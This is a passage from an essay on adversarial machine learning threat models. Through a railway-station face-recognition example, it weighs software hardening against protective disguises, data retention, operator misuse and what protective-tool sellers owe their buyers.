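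Part of this proposal has entered European practice. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits signatories not to retaliate legally against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing users' data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. The code is voluntary, and its safety chapter covers only the most capable general-purpose models. It does not protect a researcher who tests a police face recogniser or a bank's credit model, although people subject to AI systems have the most reason to want these ones tested.

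## How threat models should treat evaders with legitimate reasons

Suppose a railway station has a camera that compares every face with a police watchlist. 202 people walk past it wearing scarves with a pattern that stops the software from recognising them. Two of them are on the watchlist for violent crimes. The other 200 don't want anyone to have a record of their journeys. The supplier can harden the software against the pattern, and the station asks an engineer whether to have this done. She would normally start with a threat model, and if she followed the usual templates, she would list all 202 people as attackers.

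### Gaps in the standard templates

Biggio and Roli's template is typical, with headings for the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Vassilev and colleagues add the type of system and whether the attack takes place during training or use. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a game between attacker and defender, so it also covers who moves first, whether the game repeats and which inputs the attacker may choose.

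Threat models range from loose to strict in the inputs they allow. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show it anything. A spammer's message has to carry the advertisement. Someone who has to get past a guard must look like an ordinary person. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture heavily, as long as viewers can still enjoy the fight. Under the strictest rule, people must be unable to tell the altered input from a given original.

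One of their scenarios resembles the station example. A group of banned people wants to get any one member into an area where cameras compare faces with a list. Guards, who don't know the banned faces, make sure everyone's face is visible and watch for suspicious behaviour. The scenario doesn't include passers-by who disguise themselves for other reasons.

The definitions also don't account for evaders with legitimate reasons. Gilmer and colleagues describe adversarial examples as inputs that an adversary constructs, "intended to cause harm". Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes a system perform badly against its "intended objectives", whoever chose those objectives. Their real-world examples of people fooling face recognition are frauds. The identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half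 of 2020 to claim unemployment benefits. Prosecutors later said that a man in New Jersey had worn wigs to get false driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million scheme.

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues has no category for an operator who misuses a system against the people it is used on. Its misuse category, which applies to generative AI, covers users who get around restrictions that a developer built in to prevent harm. The taxonomy does include people whose records might leak to an attacker, but that doesn't cover a station that deliberately keeps everyone's face data, because nothing has leaked.

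Leaving out legitimate evaders also affects which technical constraints seem realistic. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need a completely indistinguishable alteration, and found no convincing example. They were looking for attacks, and Fawkes, the portrait-cloaking tool, came out two years later. A teacher who cloaks a portrait comes much closer to needing an indistinguishable alteration than a spammer does, because she starts with a particular picture and wants her friends to notice no change.

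### What hardening does to the 202 people

Once the supplier has hardened the software, it matches the two wanted men. The other 200 people aren't on the list, so the software correctly finds no match for them, as it did when their scarves worked. For them, the scarves only spoiled the vector that the software computed from each face. If the station deletes the vectors and pictures of unmatched people within seconds, a spoiled vector makes no practical difference. But if it keeps them, anyone with access can use an accurate vector to look up where a woman was on any day since.

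| With today's software | Not hardened | Hardened, unmatched faces deleted | Hardened, unmatched faces kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted people matched | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Other evaders with searchable journeys | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 200 of 200 |

Let H again be the harm prevented by stopping one wanted person's evasion, and L the loss to each of the others. Hardening does more good than harm if 2H > 200L, so H has to be more than 100 times L. With deletion, L is close to zero and the condition is easy to meet. With retention, L includes the risk that a stalker works in the control room or that a future government searches the archive. Retention also has some value to the police, because if a man commits a murder on Tuesday, the faces recorded on Monday may show where he had been. Deletion loses that evidence, but the police can still arrest anyone already on the list.

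A threat model that records only whether the software gave the right label can't represent this difference. Gilmer and colleagues equate an attacker's success with a labelling error, but add that the game might be missing something important if attackers had an easier way to reach their goal without one. The 200 travellers never needed a labelling error. An older framework that Gilmer and colleagues discuss lets attacker and defender each rate how bad every possible label would be for them. But the label for a traveller is "no match" whether the station deletes the record of her face or keeps it for ten years, so the rating would have to depend on what the operator does after the software gives its answer.

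The sum also holds only if hardening catches both wanted men. Gilmer and colleagues recommend asking whether a determined attacker would choose a perturbation at all, since someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. A wanted man who hears that his scarf no longer works can pull down a cap or use another station. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. The attackers who caused it trouble had mostly cropped, masked or blurred their images, without computing a perturbation. The 200 have less at stake and are less likely to notice that the software has changed. If each wanted man has an even chance of switching to another method, hardening catches one on average, and H has to be more than 200 times L.

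Hardening the model may also harm people without scarves. Adversarial training usually makes a model somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs, as Vassilev and colleagues note. If 50,000 other people pass the camera each day, and hardening raises the rate of false alerts from one in 500,000 faces to one in 100,000, the station would stop an innocent passenger every two days instead of every ten.

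### Reporting exposures without motives

An engineer could leave motives out of the threat model and report only what she can measure, such as a pattern cutting the match rate from 95% to 5% at distances up to ten metres. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting a system's accuracy against the strength of the attack. Comparing these curves may show that the most accurate system in ordinary use isn't the most accurate under attack, and the comparison doesn't require knowing who the attackers are.

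This approach has advantages. Engineers have no special knowledge of who deserves to stay hidden, and a measured match rate remains correct after a change of government. Vassilev and colleagues partly take this approach by making no recommendation about how much risk is acceptable, because that depends heavily on context.

But a report can leave out motives and still favour the operator. If it lists only the ways to fool the camera, the station will treat it as a list of repairs, especially when so many in the field treat robustness as good in itself. The engineer can correct this by adding the second row of the table. Whether the station keeps unmatched faces is a fact about the system, so she can report it without judging anyone in a scarf. The report still won't settle whether the station should harden the system, but whoever decides will know how the decision affects the 200.

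### A second threat model with the operator as adversary

In their study of the NeurIPS impact statements, Albert and colleagues asked why mainstream researchers so rarely see the model itself as an adversary. Some work on protective perturbations already takes a similar view. Zhang and colleagues, for example, call the owner of a picture the protector and the operator of the unwanted system the adversary. Kulynych and colleagues justify this reversal of the usual roles by noting that methods relying on an operator's goodwill fail when the operator refuses to cooperate or is causing the harm on purpose.

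For the station, the engineer could fill in the template twice:

| | Station's threat model | Travellers' threat model |
|---|---|---|
| To be protected | Matches with the watchlist | Travel without a searchable record |
| Adversary | Wanted people | The station, and anyone who obtains its records |
| Adversary's goal | Pass without an alert | Link faces to names and journeys |
| Adversary's knowledge | Which scarves seem to work | The software, and any scarf on sale |
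| Adversary's capability | Change their own appearance | Keep footage, replace the software, extend the watchlist |

The travellers' column includes dangers that no test of the recogniser would reveal. If the government adds strike organisers to the watchlist next month, the software will work exactly as before. Kulynych and colleagues explain such cases using computer scientist Michael A. Jackson's distinction between a specification, which describes what a machine should do with its inputs, and requirements, which describe the effects people want in the world. A recogniser that finds every strike organiser meets its specification, even if the public agreed to the camera only as protection against violence.

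But the travellers' threat model can't simply replace the station's, because the two wanted men are travellers too and the model, taken literally, protects them as well. A woman one of them has threatened may also pass through the station, and she wants the camera to work.

The engineer learns more by comparing the columns. The station loses little by deleting unmatched faces, and the travellers get most of what they want. Hardening the system against the scarf helps the station, and does the 200 much less harm if deletion comes first. A watchlist limited by law to violent crime would reassure travellers without helping the two men. Somebody with authority over the station has to settle the conflicts that remain, such as whether to keep footage for murder investigations.

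Kulynych and colleagues also argue that an operator that acts to defeat a protective tool exposes its own need to stay in control. That conclusion is too hasty here, because a station that only wanted to catch two violent men would also harden its software. The station would reveal much more about its aims if it then refused to delete unmatched faces.

### Hardening that depends on use

In their 2020 paper, Albert and colleagues argue that hardening should depend on who will use the system and for what. Engineers who secure a product should therefore ask how customers deploy it. The paper recommends that vendors turn away some clients, adopt the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, and work out with other interested groups what the principles require of the industry. One requirement is due diligence, which means finding out before a sale whose rights the customer might violate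 with the product. The paper also recommends that designers make abuse harder, for example with compulsory logs of how customers use a system and what attacks it faces, or with a mechanism that disables the system when it detects misuse.

At the station, due diligence would start with finding out who can add names to the watchlist and what happens to unmatched faces. The supplier could then agree to harden the software only if the contract requires unmatched faces to be deleted. Albert and colleagues don't propose this arrangement, but it would achieve the outcome in the best column of the table, and it fits ordinary security practice. Biggio and Roli advise designers to simulate attacks before a system goes into use and to develop countermeasures where they judge them necessary, and designers could consider who the customer is when making that judgement.

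The bargain depends on how much leverage the supplier has over the station. A new owner might start keeping faces two years later, when the supplier can do little except withhold updates. A supplier who expects to lose the sale to a less scrupulous competitor has a reason not to ask. In Europe, a supplier may also struggle to sell a deliberately unhardened version once Article 15 of the AI Act applies, so it might have to refuse the sale. An operator that can use published defences may not need the supplier.

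The built-in safeguards also need care. A log of "the nature and form of attacks" at the station could become a record of when each of the 200 people passed and what they were wearing, which is what they were trying to avoid. A daily count would give an inspector nearly as much information about the system without identifying anyone. Automatic shutdown faces the same problem as guessing an evader's motive, because software can't distinguish a watchlist of violent men from a watchlist of strike organisers. It could still respond to cruder signs, such as a list that grows from 200 faces to 20,000 overnight.

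### Giving evaders another way to object

While a scarf is the only way to object to the camera, wearing one is very weak evidence of guilt. Only two of the 202 evaders, about 1%, are wanted. Suppose the station now guarantees deletion and lets outsiders check. If both wanted men go on wearing the scarf and a share s of the other 200 do too, then

share of evaders who are wanted = 2 / (2 + 200s)

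If 180 of the 200 stop, s is 0.1 and the share rises to 2 in 22, or about 9%. Wearing a scarf is then much stronger evidence than before, but ten of every eleven wearers are still innocent. 198 of the 200 would have to stop for half of the wearers to be wanted.

Guaranteed deletion is a better alternative than a second entrance without a camera or a register of people who have opted out. The two wanted men could use the second entrance as easily as everybody else, and a register would require travellers to hand over their faces, much as Clearview AI asked for identity documents. With guaranteed deletion, the software compares each face before deleting it, which satisfies the traveller who wants no record without helping the wanted men. The station's operator also learns something about motives from who accepts the guarantee, without asking anyone to explain.

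The 20 people who keep their scarves on aren't a random sample of the original 200. One may have a violent former husband in the police. Another may expect the government to put her on the watchlist for her politics. People like these have some of the strongest reasons to hide and the least reason to trust a guarantee, so stopping everyone in a scarf would hurt them most. Once a trustworthy alternative exists, the operator is more justified in hardening its software, but not in treating the remaining evaders as suspects.

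An appeal helps a passenger whom the software has wrongly matched, but the 200 never receive a decision they could appeal. Giving researchers access would help the 200 more, because an auditor could check whether the station really deletes faces. The auditor could also wear the scarf in an agreed test without being mistaken for an attacker.

Zhang and colleagues say that a workable procedure for proving where a picture came from has to explain who may run the test, what secrets they must reveal, how they report uncertainty and how the accused can contest the result. An audit of the station has to explain the same things. For example, an auditor who searches the archive for her own face and doesn't find it should report that a copy may exist on another server.

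Kulynych and colleagues present protective tools as countermeasures for people who have no regulation or other way to hold an operator to account. By that reasoning, the case for wearing the scarf weakens as these alternatives improve. There is still some reason to wear it after the audit, because the station could later stop deleting faces without telling anyone.

### Masks, patterned clothes and gait

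Hardening can also change what both sides do next. Albert and colleagues imagine a government that uses face recognition to suppress a peaceful protest. The protesters put on masks, so the government adopts methods that recognise partly covered faces. The protesters turn to patterned clothing, and the government hardens its software with a toolkit published by the Chinese company Baidu. When the protesters switch to printed spectacles, the government stops using faces and identifies people by their irises or gait. It is much harder for a protester to change her walk for a whole afternoon than to wear a scarf until she gets home.

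The paper acknowledges that this "may seem speculative and far-fetched". Each step relies on a previously published technique, but the paper cites no government that has taken these steps in this order.

Spammers and filter makers have a documented history of escalation. Biggio and Roli report that after spammers began putting their messages into pictures, filter makers stored fingerprints of known spam pictures and used software to read the text in suspect ones. When spammers added noise to defeat this, filter makers trained classifiers on simpler visual features. Picture spam has since declined, though spammers keep inventing other tricks. The escalation led filters to inspect attachments as well as text, a mild version of the move from face recognition to gait recognition. But spammers send millions of messages for money and can quickly see what gets through. A protester may never learn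 whether her scarf worked, so she has much less feedback to adapt to.

The evidence from surveillance only partly fits the scenario. The snoods in the study of designers' disguises became less effective because software improved in general, not because anyone adapted it to them. In England and Wales, the government responded to face coverings at protests by creating a new criminal offence. A travellers' threat model should therefore include legal powers among the operator's capabilities, since banning a disguise may be easier than building a better recogniser.

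The scenario is also a weaker argument against hardening than it first appears. The government turns to gait recognition because its hardened face recogniser still fails. If hardening had worked, the government would have had less reason to look for another method. If every vendor had refused to help, it might have moved to gait recognition sooner. The scenario gives good reason to expect that both hardening and evasion will prompt further responses, and to put more weight on limits, such as compulsory deletion, that would apply to gait as well as to faces.

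The contest is also unequal, as Kulynych and colleagues warn. A wanted man in a criminal gang may be able to pay for a new disguise every month, while most of the 200 bought one scarf.

### What a protective tool owes its users

The scarf's sellers should also have a threat model and show it to buyers. The operator can respond after the scarf is released, so the threat model should assume that the operator will train on the scarf and later install a better recogniser. Gilmer and colleagues note that a defender can train on samples from any method that doesn't depend on the defender's own model, and an operator can get such samples by buying the scarf.

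Sellers should also describe how much protection people can expect over the whole time they will use a product. If a scarf works on 95% of walks past a station camera, a commuter who passes twice a day can expect the software to recognise her about once every ten working days. If the station keeps its footage, the seller should tell her to assume that next year's recogniser will identify her in all of it.

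The scarf protects against only one way of identifying her. Zhang and colleagues list filters designed against ordinary face recognisers and others designed against general-purpose models that interpret both pictures and text. Such a model might identify the commuter by her coat and bicycle, and her travel card still gives her name at the ticket gate. Kulynych and colleagues admit that when an operator tracks people through many channels at once, a protective tool would have to create a convincing double of the whole person.

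Buyers can't test any of this themselves, so the quality of the seller's tests matters. Caution is justified, since Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that turned out to be weaker than their designers had reported. They also suggest checking whether a defence scores better against a stronger attacker. An attacker with more knowledge or freedom can do anything a weaker one can, so a better score probably means the test was poor. Similarly, if a seller reports that a scarf hides 90% of wearers from ordinary software and 95% from software trained to defeat it, the second program was probably trained badly.
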